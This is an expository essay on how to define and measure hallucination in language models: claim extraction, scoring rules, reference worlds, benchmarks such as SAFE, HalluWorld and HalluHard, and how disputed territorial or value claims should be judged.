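Evaluators also have to decide which parts of an answer make no checkable claim. They miss errors if they drop too much, but keeping too much means judging statements such as "The question is considered cute", which FActScore's prompt produced from an informal medical answer.

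Metropolitansky and Larson compared four systems on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, after three annotators had marked which sentences contained factual claims:

| System | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Sentences without factual claims correctly skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
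| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |

SAFE and DnD, another system from 2024, extracted claims from almost every sentence, while VeriScore missed over 40% of the checkable details. Claimify had the best balance between these extremes, but Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the tests, and used the same language model to extract the claims and to judge them. SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without factual claims, so their low figures in the last column are unsurprising.

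### Combining the verdicts

Scoring an answer by its share of supported claims gives partial credit, which is useful for measuring gradual improvement. Min and colleagues compare two biographies that score 66.7 and 10 per cent, where a stricter rule would give both zero. But the score depends on how finely the evaluator divides the text, and a model can raise it by adding easy true claims or leaving out doubtful ones.

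Under Liu and colleagues' rule that one false claim makes an output a hallucination, the verdict doesn't depend on the division, provided that the claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$ together state exactly what the text $y$ states:

$$y \text{ is true} \iff c_1 \text{ is true and } \dots \text{ and } c_n \text{ is true}$$

If $y$ is false, every such division contains at least one false claim. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model summarises an article about a company that missed its sales forecasts. The summary states that the company exceeded them and that its chief executive praised its strong performance "despite supply chain challenges". Liu and colleagues list three claims, one true and two false. They leave out the supply problems, which the article confirms. Including them would raise the share of true claims from 33 to 50 per cent, but the summary would still count as a hallucination.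 If extraction changes the meaning, however, as in the advice about rare tests, a single false claim that it introduces is enough to make a true answer count as a hallucination.

The rule also penalizes long answers heavily. ChatGPT's biographies in Min and colleagues' study contained about 35 claims each. If a model had a 98 per cent chance of getting each claim right, independently of the others, only about half of its biographies would be free of error ($0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$). This severity may be appropriate for a legal document, where one false statement may do serious harm, but it hides most of the difference between two chatbots that both make occasional mistakes.

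Neither rule penalises an answer for being too short. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it. SAFE's developers therefore use an F1 score, called $F_1@K$, which combines precision, here the share of claims that the evidence supports, with recall relative to a target number of claims $K$. If $S$ is the number of supported claims, recall is:

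$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) $$

An answer with ten claims, all supported, has perfect precision but an $F_1@64$ of 0.27. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the original tests, 92.8 per cent, but an $F_1@64$ of 73.5. The definer must also choose the target number of claims, which affects the score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with a target of 64 claims and 66.4 with a target of 178. Finer division also increases $S$, so it can raise recall without adding information. *LongRecall* (2025), which measures recall against a reference text, requires the evaluator to divide the answer and the reference equally finely.

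Counting errors instead of calculating a share would give one error under either division of the sentence about Curie. But the number of errors in a text can also depend on how one analyses it, as Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, reports from his 2023 study with Thomson and Sundararajan. If a match report states that Lyon beat Paris when Paris beat Lyon, one annotator could mark a single error, the verb, while another could mark two, the names of the teams.

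Reiter also objects to giving all errors the same weight. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly states that the patient was vomiting, the patient may receive the wrong treatment. The same mistake about the patient's wife probably won't affect the patient's care. An evaluator can give serious errors more weight, so that a system with more errors can still score better if its errors do less harm. The definition then has to state how serious each kind of error is, which depends on what the reader will use the text for.

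## Choosing what the claims are checked against

After dividing an answer into claims, an evaluator has to check each one against a reference. The verdict can depend entirely on which reference the evaluator chooses, as with the reply about Sherlock Holmes's address.

The main candidates are a supplied document, a database, the model's training data, a simulated environment and the world itself. They differ in how much they cover and in whether anyone can write them down. For example, a database of restaurants is easy to write down but contains nothing about vaccines, while the world covers every subject but is impossible to write down in full.

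### Comparing an output with its input

Van Deemter asks questions about logical consequence, such as whether the input and the output follow from each other or contradict each other. He also treats tautologies, which are true whatever the facts are, and outputs that contradict themselves as separate cases. These questions are easiest to apply when a program turns a few items of data into a sentence and the data are the reference.

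For his data on the cheap Italian restaurant x, the possible outputs fall into seven types:

| Type | Output follows from input? | Input follows from output? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: well matched | Yes | Yes | "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" |
| 1a: too weak | Yes | No | "x is an Italian restaurant" |
| 1b: tautology | Yes | No | "x is Italian or not" |
| 2a: too strong | No | Yes | "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" |
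| 2b: self-contradictory | No | Yes | "x is a veggie steak restaurant" |
| 3a: independent of the input | No | No | "x is a veggie restaurant" |
| 3b: contradicts the input | No | No | "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" |

The output "x is a veggie restaurant" doesn't follow from the data, which don't mention vegetarian food. The data don't follow from it either, since a vegetarian restaurant could be expensive and Indian. But a cheap Italian restaurant could be vegetarian, so the output doesn't contradict the data and belongs in type 3a. The data follow from "x is a veggie steak restaurant" only because that output contradicts itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

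In the Norwegian restaurant example, the output contradicts the data only because the data format allows one value for "food". A real restaurant could serve both Italian and Norwegian food, and if the format allowed several values, the same sentence would move from type 3b to type 3a. So even for three items of data, a definition needs rules about what the data exclude.

The classification also doesn't distinguish outputs by how much information they add or what they are about. "The cat is on the mat" belongs to the same type as "x is a veggie restaurant", because both are logically independent of the input. Van Deemter finds these limitations acceptable as long as people know about them.

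Van Deemter's classification applies in full only when the task is to express all the information in the input, as in his restaurant example and arguably in translation. A summary should follow from its source, but the source need not follow from the summary, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Unrestricted question answering and essay writing lack a clear input. An evaluator can still identify tautologies and self-contradictions in the output, but otherwise has to ask whether it is objectively true. Van Deemter doubts that this question always has an objective answer, for instance when the output is a political essay.

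The reference can change even within a simple task. In a pilot study, van Deemter and his colleagues asked experts to apply the classification to commercial advertisements. Some contained remarks that did not follow from the data, such as "This place has a family-friendly atmosphere". The researchers encouraged the experts to let these pass because a dissatisfied customer would struggle to prove them false in court. Van Deemter notes that this replaces asking whether a claim follows from the input with asking whether it is likely to be true.

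### A reference world, a view and a policy

Liu and colleagues propose a definition that is meant to cover every kind of reference. It has four components:

- The reference world $W = (S, H, R)$ consists of a set $S$ of possible states of the world, a set $H$ of possible histories, such as instructions and dialogue, and rules $R$ about which states and histories can occur together.
- The view function $V(W, x)$ selects the part of the world that is relevant to the input $x$ and available to the model.
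- The conflict policy $P$ determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function $T_{W,P}(x, c)$ assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to each claim $c$.

If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$, then:

$$y \text{ is a hallucination} \iff T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false for some } c \in C(y)$$

The reference world can be a document, a database, a game or a web page. It includes a record of past events because the truth of a claim can depend on what has already happened. In a game, "the agent can see the object" may be true only if the agent has picked up a lamp or opened a door. On a web page, a user might tell an agent to click "Submit" to make a payment when the only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that reports clicking "Submit" has hallucinated a button, whereas one that sees the page correctly but clicks "Cancel" has made a mistake in planning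 or in following instructions.

The policy settles the example of Sherlock Holmes. The input $x$ contains the passage that places him at 221B Baker Street, and the output contains the claim $c$ that he has no real address. Suppose that policy $P_1$ gives the passage priority over all other knowledge, and policy $P_2$ gives priority to facts about the real world. Then:

$$T_{W,P_1}(x, c) = \text{false} \qquad T_{W,P_2}(x, c) = \text{true}$$

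The same sentence is a hallucination under $P_1$ but not under $P_2$. If the model had answered that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, that answer would be a hallucination under $P_2$ but not under $P_1$. But the policy matters only if the passage and the facts conflict. If "lives at 221B Baker Street" means "lives there in the stories", then both statements are true and there is no conflict to resolve. Whoever writes the definition therefore has to fix what the sentences mean before choosing a policy.

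Many developers choose something like $P_1$. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes a ranking of how faithful models are to such documents, which the company Vectara has maintained since 2023. The paper reports that models often add unsupported information or contradict the documents even when the documents are relevant. A model that silently corrected an error in a document would lose marks by this standard.

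Liu and colleagues say that their definition includes earlier ones as special cases. For summaries, this depends on a rule in their example that the source article is a "complete and authoritative" description of events. The article on Zac Goldsmith's nomination did not give the year of the election. If articles can leave things out, the claim that the election was in 2016 is unknown, so adding "2016" to a summary is not a hallucination under their definition. Maynez and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, though a true one. To get their verdict, we can keep the claim unknown and add a rule that a summary may not contain unknown claims. This is simpler than treating whatever the article doesn't support as false, which would make the claim false for every year, so the reference world would contain an election that took place in no year.

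The formal definition also doesn't fully match Liu and colleagues' explanation of it. They write that hallucination covers only errors that come from an incorrect picture of the world, and they exclude cases in which a model is uncertain but has learned to sound confident because training rewarded it. But the truth function takes only the input and the claim, so it returns the same value for DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays whether the model had stored a wrong date or was guessing. To separate these cases, the definition would need another input describing the model's internal state.

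### Worlds built for the test

The definition is easiest to apply when the reference world is artificial. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2026) tests models in three domains and specifies the world, the view and the conflict policy for each. In the gridworlds, an agent moves around a map of squares containing objects, doors, fires and floods, and the model answers 839 questions about what is there or what will happen. The chess domain has 350 questions about positions from real puzzles, altered by random legal moves so that models cannot rely on familiar positions. The terminal domain has 529 questions about the logs of an AI agent carrying out software tasks on a Linux computer.

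The model has to answer in a fixed form. In the gridworlds, for example, it answers with yes or no, a number, a location or "can't determine". This avoids most of the earlier decisions, because nobody has to interpret a sentence or divide an answer into claims. A program compares the model's answer with the state of the game or the recorded answer.

These are the overall hallucination rates for some of the models:

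| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with extended thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 62.9% | 51.8% |

The averages combine very different error rates for different kinds of question. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 made errors on only 0.4 per cent of questions about things directly in view, but on 25.3 per cent of questions that required it to predict the effects of events. Extended thinking, in which a model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on such predictions from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent, but lowered GPT-5.5's error rate in chess from 48.3 to 0.3 per cent.

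Liu and colleagues also put conflicting information in some of the worlds. In the gridworlds, their policy is that the agent's own observations override signs and notice boards, but even strong models sometimes relied on a misleading sign. An accurate notice board could also increase errors. On one level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0 per cent of the time with the board and 28.4 per cent without it. In chess, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3 to 4.0 per cent when a line of text described the position with two pieces swapped, although the model was also given the correct board.

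The labels are exact in the gridworlds and in chess, where the game's own rules determine the answers. They are less clear-cut in the terminal domain because a language model helped decide what the right answers were, even though the marking follows a rule. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions using records of how the computer's files had changed, and also rated whether each question had an unambiguous answer.

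Questions that the model cannot answer from what it has seen cause a problem for the definition. Suppose a room contains a key but the agent has not entered it. If the model answers "yes" when asked whether there is a key, its claim is true in the reference world, so it isn't a hallucination under the definition. But the right answer in the benchmark is "can't determine", because the model has no evidence either way. To reject the lucky guess, the verdict has to depend on the view $V$ as well as the world $W$. In the terminal domain, even GPT-5.5 failed 23.1 per cent of the questions that tested whether it would express such uncertainty.

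### Open questions and "real-world facts"

Liu and colleagues use "real-world facts" as the reference world for questions that people ask a chatbot without supplying a document. In their example, a user asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won it "for his masterful novels exploring themes of alienation and surrealism". They mark the claim that Murakami won as false because official Nobel records show that Jon Fosse did.

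This works because the records are nearly equivalent to the fact: a person becomes a laureate when the Swedish Academy awards the prize, and the announcement names the winner. But Liu and colleagues also mark as true the claim that Murakami's novels explore alienation and surrealism. No official record lists the themes of his novels, so this verdict relies on the judgement of critics or readers. Neither claim includes the word "masterful", and the example gives no rule for omitting it.

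If the reference is the world itself, the truth function reduces to this:

$$T_{\text{world}}(x, c) = \text{true} \iff c \text{ is true}$$

This definition is correct but no more useful to a program than Tarski's schema (T) was for "It's a warm day". It moves the problem of defining "fact" into the component $W$ without solving it.

Liu and colleagues largely accept this. They acknowledge that open question answering has no complete reference world, and recommend a limited one with a version number, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date or a set of clinical guidelines. The evaluator then judges whether claims are consistent with that source, not whether they are true. They concede that the choice of policy for handling disagreements between sources may be subjective, and ask evaluators to state it.

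A limited reference makes the definition much more precise, but it also changes what the definition measures. A claim that repeats an error in the chosen copy of Wikipedia counts as true, and a true claim about an obscure artist with no article is at best unknown. The smaller the reference, the more often this happens. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) creates test cases by inserting a single unsupported statement into an otherwise consistent text. Its reference is one answer or summary that people have verified, and the inserted statement is a hallucination because that text doesn't support it, with no other source consulted. The same standard, applied to free-form answers, would reject every true detail missing from the reference text.

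### The training data as the reference

One could instead judge a model only by what it had a chance to learn. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), factual correctness requires an outside authority on the truth, whereas hallucination can be defined by whether the response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. When a model answers from memory, that evidence is its training data. *HalluLens* defines extrinsic hallucination this way and separates it from factual correctness. This approach is fair because a model's training data can't include events that happened after training ended, and it seems to avoid having to define "fact" for the whole world.

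However, the training data contain contradictions. In a footnote, van Deemter considers treating all the data that determine a model's response as its input, and notes that this input would tend to be inconsistent. In classical logic, an inconsistent reference is useless. Suppose that the training data include both "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat", and let $B$ be any claim. If the Earth is flat, then either the Earth is flat or $B$ is true. Since the Earth is not flat, $B$ must be true. Every claim therefore follows from the training data, and no output could be a hallucination. Paraconsistent logics block this argument, but van Deemter warns that using one would complicate the idea that an output follows from its input. A conflict policy, such as trusting encyclopedias over anonymous posts, would also help, but somebody would have to choose which sources to trust.

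Most evaluators also cannot search the training data, because developers rarely publish it. *HalluLens* therefore builds questions from Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that nearly all large models were trained on Wikipedia. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) accept a similar definition of hallucination in *HalluHard*, but they point out that a model may have learned about a subject from other pages, so an answer that contradicts a Wikipedia article may still agree with something in the training data.

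Questions about things that don't exist avoid much of this difficulty. *HalluLens* includes a test that asks about invented entities, which a model should decline to describe. An invented animal is absent from the world and almost certainly from the training data, so a confident description of it fails against either reference. But a model that does well on this test may not do as well on real subjects. In an experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers than questions about real but obscure ones. They suspect that the training data contains just enough about obscure things to encourage a guess.

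### Whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim

Fan and colleagues' solution is to make the model name its own reference. Their benchmark starts conversations with 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and another model then asks two follow-up questions. In the first three subjects, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic grader searches for each source and applies two tests:

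1. Reference: does the source exist, and are the details of the citation correct?
2. Content: does the source support the claim?

A claim is a hallucination if it fails either test. For example, a model cited a paper on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and claimed that the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim passes the first test because the paper exists, but it fails the second because the paper requires reference answers that do not change over time.

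The failure rates for research questions show how different the two tests are. The last column is the difference between the other two. It gives the minimum share of claims that cited a real source correctly but were not supported by it:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Real source, no support (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |
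| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |

Web search removed most of the invented references for both models, but it hardly changed the last column for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models could not open PDF files, the main format for many research papers. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT cited research papers more often.

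Across all four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result, 30.2 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent without web search. GPT-5.2 with thinking scored 38.2 per cent with web search and 53.8 per cent without it. These results date from February 2026.

Outside programming, the benchmark described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* measures faithfulness to a source that the model chose itself. The article says that the best system produces "incorrect information" in nearly a third of cases, but the benchmark does not measure how often the model is wrong about the world. A claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it, as when a model learns a fact from one paper and attributes it to another. A false claim also passes if the cited source makes the same mistake. Faithfulness to the source is still important to a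 lawyer who has to cite it in court.

A model's citation is also weak evidence about its training data. Fan and colleagues treat a quotation they can verify as evidence that the model is drawing on the quoted document. This is reasonable for a model without web search, but a model that has just found the document online may never have seen it in training. A wrong citation doesn't show that the claim was missing from the training data either.

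An evaluation may also check claims against less text than it names as its reference. SAFE nominally checks claims against the web, but Fan and colleagues point out that it reads only the short extracts shown in search results. A true claim can therefore fail because the supporting passage is further down the page. Their grader opens the whole document and selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text to judge the claim. In a small test of just over 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators on 87.9 per cent of content verdicts, compared with 81.8 per cent for SAFE.

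### Facts that change

A reference that was accurate when someone compiled it can become out of date. Suppose that Alvarez is the chief executive of a company until March 2026, when Brandt replaces her. A user asks in June 2026 who runs the company. The verdict on each answer depends on the reference:

| Reference | "Alvarez" | "Brandt" |
|---|---|---|
| Training data up to December 2025 | True | False |
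| Copy of Wikipedia from January 2026 | True | False |
| News report from March 2026, supplied with the question | False | True |
| The world in June 2026 | False | True |

If the evaluator uses the January copy of Wikipedia, a model that searches the web in June and finds the right answer gets a worse mark than one that relies on its memory. The evaluator could mark both answers "unknown", since the January copy contains no information about June, but the same reasoning would make "Paris is the capital of France" unknown the day after the copy was made. Whoever writes the definition also needs a rule about which facts will probably stay the same and for how long.

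A claim with a date, such as "Alvarez ran the company in January 2026", stays true, and any accurate reference that covers that month can confirm it, but most answers do not include a date. Benchmark designers often avoid the problem by leaving out questions whose answers change, as SimpleQA does. This keeps the ground truth valid for longer, but the benchmark contains nothing about current prices, office-holders or sports results.

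Researchers also disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. Fan and colleagues attribute it to stale training data and treat it as a separate kind of failure, and Bowen Xu also excludes it. *HalluWorld* counts a model as hallucinating if it relies on an old value after a newer one has appeared in the log, and 187 of its 529 terminal questions test for this. These positions are compatible if the verdict depends on what the model could see. "Alvarez" is then outdated if the model answers from memory, but a hallucination if the news report was part of the input. To express this in the formal definition with $W$, $P$ and $T$, the definer must either choose a different reference world for each case or make the truth function depend on the view. The distinction helps developers decide what to fix, but the user gets the wrong chief executive's name either way.

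Software has the same problem on a shorter timescale. For programming questions, Fan and colleagues count a call to a function that doesn't exist as a hallucination, such as a call to `read_jsonl` in the data-analysis package pandas. A package is an unusually good reference because anyone can look up whether it contains a function. But developers add and remove functions, so a call that is a hallucination for one version may be correct for the next, and the definition has to name the version.

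## Claims on which places, authorities or experts differ

You can check whether a software package contains a function by looking in its files, but there is no equivalent way to settle whether Crimea is part of Ukraine. Everyone understands the claim, but Ukraine affirms it and Russia denies it, and more data would not bring them to agree. Anyone defining correctness has to know why people disagree about such a claim before deciding how to classify it.

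### Four kinds of disagreement

Some facts exist only because people accept certain rules. The philosopher John Searle called these institutional facts and gave their general form as "X counts as Y in C", where C is a context. A piece of printed plastic counts as a ten-pound note in Britain because of British rules about money, whereas a mountain would have the same height without any rules. Institutional facts are easy to check when a single institution decides them, as the Swedish Academy decides who wins the Nobel Prize in Literature.

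Claims about borders are harder to judge, because states set borders and can disagree about them. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and counts it as Russian territory. Ukraine counts it as Ukrainian, and the UN General Assembly has backed Ukraine's territorial integrity. If international law overrides both states' laws, there is one true answer and one of the governments is wrong. Otherwise, the claim that Crimea is Russian is true under Russian law and false under Ukrainian law.

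Other rules vary by jurisdiction without dispute, so whether a claim about them is true depends on the place. "Cars must keep to the left" is true in Britain and false in France, and drivers in both countries accept this.

In unsettled science, by contrast, the truth doesn't depend on what experts think or where they live. Physicists disagree about whether dark matter consists of axions, which are hypothetical particles. A chatbot that says it does may be right, but nobody can yet confirm it.

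People also disagree about values and tastes. No discovery about liquorice would settle whether it is tasty. Disputes over whether sanctions on a country are justified are a less clear case, since people offer evidence and arguments on both sides, and some philosophers think moral claims are true or false like any others. Philosophers disagree about whether truth varies between people in these cases or only opinion does.

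### One sentence under three theories

Suppose Anna says, "Liquorice is tasty," and Ben replies, "No, it isn't." They have eaten from the same bag.

According to realism, a claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it, even if nobody can find out which, so either Anna or Ben is mistaken. The main objection is that nothing seems to make one of them right. A realist has to suppose there is a fact about tastiness beyond who enjoys liquorice, and nobody knows how to detect such a fact. The objection is weak against realism about dark matter, because physicists know what kind of evidence would count.

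Contextualism adds a hidden parameter to the sentence, as it did for Pia's green leaves. "Tasty" means tasty by the speaker's standard, so Anna and Ben are each right about their own taste. The main objection is that this removes their disagreement. "No, it isn't" is a natural reply to someone who calls liquorice tasty, whereas Ben can't sensibly answer Anna's "I am tired" with "No, I'm not" because he feels fresh.

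In a 2004 paper, Max Kölbel defined a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. This is impossible if truth is the same for everyone and believing something untrue is always a mistake. If Anna believes that liquorice is tasty and Ben believes that it is not, one of them must then be mistaken. Kölbel therefore proposes a form of relativism in which truth is relative to a perspective, and people make a mistake only when they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective.

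In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane makes truth depend on who is judging a statement as well as on the occasion when it was made. Suppose Anna praised liquorice at ten and lost her taste for it at forty. A contextualist would count the old remark as true, because it was about her taste at the time. For MacFarlane, it is false as she assesses it now, and she should take it back if someone challenges her.

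If $s$ is the sentence, $c$ the context in which Anna says it and $a$ the assessor, the theories need these truth functions:

| Theory | Truth function | Verdict on Anna's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | $T(s)$ | The same for everyone, though perhaps unknown |
| Contextualism | $T(s, c)$ | True whoever judges it, because Anna likes liquorice |
| Relativism | $T(s, c, a)$ | True for Anna, false for Ben |

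The main objection to relativism comes from an argument by Gareth Evans. If a statement can be correct for one judge and incorrect for another, it is unclear which judge the speaker should try to satisfy. MacFarlane answers that speakers should assert what is true by their own present standards and withdraw it if those standards change.

His answer works for people but not for a chatbot, which has never tasted anything. Contextualism has the same problem, because the hidden parameter is normally the speaker's taste. A definition could use the user's taste instead, but "Liquorice is tasty" then becomes a prediction that the user will like it. Under relativism, the verdict function $V(x, y, c)$ needs the assessor as a further input, so publishing a single hallucination rate means choosing an assessor.

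No theory suits all four kinds of claim. Realism fits dark matter. Contextualism fits the rule about driving, because people who state different rules for different places aren't disagreeing. It fits Crimea less well. Russian officials reject the sentence "Crimea is part of Ukraine", but they could accept it if it meant only that Ukrainian law counts Crimea as Ukrainian.

### Choosing a rule for disputed claims

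A definition of hallucination needs a rule for judging disputed claims, though it doesn't have to settle the philosophy. One option is to pick an authority. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of language models from how many facts they can recall, takes answers from Wikidata, a free database. Wikidata lists Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. It lists Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine. For contested places like these, the researchers either dropped the question, as they did with Loaita Cay, or accepted Wikidata's choice. Picking an authority always gives a definite verdict, but a model that can describe a dispute accurately can still be marked wrong for naming another claimant.

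Another option is to return a separate verdict for each authority. "Crimea is part of Ukraine" is then true on Ukraine's account and false on Russia's. This loses no information, but deciding whether a chatbot that writes the sentence has hallucinated still requires a rule for combining the verdicts. If a claim counts as a hallucination only when every authority rejects it, any claim that even one authority accepts will pass.

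The definer can also require the model to attribute disputed claims, which means rewriting "$p$" as "authority $A$ holds that $p$". Here are some claims with and without attribution:

| Claim | On Ukraine's account | On Russia's account |
|---|---|---|
| Crimea is part of Ukraine. | True | False |
| Crimea is part of Russia. | False | True |
| Ukraine holds that Crimea is part of Ukraine. | True | True |
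| Russia holds that Crimea is part of Russia. | True | True |
| Ukraine holds that Crimea is part of Russia. | False | False |

Both governments agree on the last three rows, because the truth of an attributed claim depends on what the authority has stated and not on whether the authority is right:

$$\text{``}A \text{ holds that } p\text{''} \text{ is true} \iff A \text{ has stated that } p$$

An evaluator can check this against official documents without taking a side. As the last row shows, the model can still hallucinate, but only by misreporting someone's position.

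### False balance and the choice of whom to name

Attribution makes it too easy to avoid error. "The Flat Earth Society holds that the Earth is flat" is true, and a model could turn almost any falsehood into a true statement by attributing it to someone who believes it. Even when every attribution is accurate, a reader who sees one authority on each side may conclude that the question is open. A definition therefore needs a rule for when a claim is disputed enough to attribute. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of 21 international disputes over who invented or discovered something, included a dispute only if a peer-reviewed source documented the competing claims. This rule excludes most fringe claims, but it also lets academic reviewers decide which disputes are real.

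Attribution can also fail to answer the user's question. Someone planning a trip to Crimea needs to know who runs the border posts, and a list of official positions doesn't provide that. It is often better to replace the disputed claim with claims that both sides accept, such as that Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014. But this only works if the user wanted to know about control.

The model must also choose whose views to report. A government has an official position on its borders, but no one speaks for all physicists on dark matter. Even for states, the choice of source affects what the reader learns. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare topics from Russian and Ukrainian state media, with the country labels removed. On the Crimean referendum, the Russian reports gave 96–97 per cent support for "reunification" and emphasised turnout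 and procedure. The Ukrainian reports described an illegitimate annexation under military pressure. A summary could attribute the figure to Russian media and omit the military pressure without making a false claim.

Chatbots currently choose their sources unevenly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports an audit of six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. In a study by the start-up Forum AI, four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35 per cent of their answers on foreign policy, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. That figure is hard to interpret because the newspaper's account doesn't separate the different uses of such sources. The Russian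 broadcaster RT, for example, is a poor source for what happened in Crimea but a reasonable one for what the Russian government wants people to believe.

Developers have to write their own rules for disputed claims. The instructions used to generate training data for *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, call for balance in disputes over sovereignty and a fair account of "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". If the model can't follow the instructions safely and accurately, it must refuse to answer. The instructions don't specify which country's claims to present when two countries claim the same land.

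An evaluator who has picked one authority may penalise accurate attribution. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. An answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), and fails automatically if it contains certain phrases associated with the Chinese Communist Party, such as "inalienable part" of China. "Beijing holds that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" would therefore fail, although both Taipei and Beijing would accept it as a true report of Beijing's position. Ko found that the failed answers in Chinese more often contained wording such as "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China".

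GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none. These scores measure agreement with one party's position, so they measure correctness only for someone who accepts that party as the authority. Ko also reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but in the published results five models received identical verdicts in both languages, so only 12 had verdicts that differed by language.

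### Asking models who owns a territory

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, took a more cautious approach. They compiled a table of 251 territories from Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes and asked models, in English and in the claimants' languages, to choose each territory's owner from among its claimants. The table names the controlling country for 161 territories and gives "unknown" for the other 90. Because ownership is disputed, they measured "concurrence" with the table instead of accuracy. For the 90 unknowns, they measured only whether a model's answers agreed with one another.

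When asked about a disputed territory in the language of the country that controls it, GPT-4 named that country 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent in the other claimants' languages. Instructing the model to begin "As a UN peacekeeper" narrowed this gap from 13.7 to 6.9 percentage points, while instructing it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language was used widened it to 20.3. Asked about Crimea in Russian, GPT-4 chose Russia but noted the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. In Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and noted that the annexation was illegal. When instructed to answer as a peacekeeper, it chose Ukraine in both languages.

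Using control as the standard makes the table easier to compile, but it can conflict with international recognition. Israel controls the Golan Heights, but the area is internationally considered Syrian. GPT-4 answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, and again added a note about recognition. That answer is correct about who controls the area but wrong about recognised sovereignty.

Models newer than GPT-4 also give different answers in different languages. In September 2026, Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement, in 112 languages, with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, ten favouring Russia's side and ten favouring Ukraine's. Subtracting the average agreement with Ukraine's side from the average agreement with Russia's gives a balance between −100 and 100.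 The balance was negative in every language, meaning the models leaned towards Ukraine, but it ranged from −70.5 in Ukrainian to −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. In Russian, it was −45.0.

Software translated the statements, and nobody independently confirmed that the translations were equivalent. Small differences between languages may therefore come from the translation, but the gap of 25.5 points between Ukrainian and Russian is harder to explain that way. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training data may explain the pattern, but did not trace the pattern to that data.

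Under realism, a statement and its translation have the same truth value, so a model whose agreement varies with the language is responding to something other than the truth. A relativist could excuse the variation by judging each answer's truth from the user's perspective. But a chatbot could then avoid hallucinating by telling people what they already believe. Li and colleagues accept that answers may adapt to a user's culture in some matters, but think it a problem if users receive different facts about territorial disputes because of the language they write in.

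The form of a question can also rule out the answer that someone defining correctness would prefer. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five models about four East Asian disputes in four languages. Human evaluators labelled each response as Korean, Chinese, Japanese or "invalid", a label that covered balanced answers, refusals and irrelevant replies. Bllossom, a small Korean model, gave 12 "invalid" responses out of 16 when it could answer freely, and none when it had to choose between two countries. The labels suit a study of national bias, but a definition of correctness should not put a balanced account of a dispute in the same category as an irrelevant reply.

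### Rules that differ and law that nobody has settled

Legal claims include some of the easiest to check and some of the hardest. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) define legal hallucinations as text that is "not consistent with legal facts". This definition works well for claims about whether a case exists or which court decided it.

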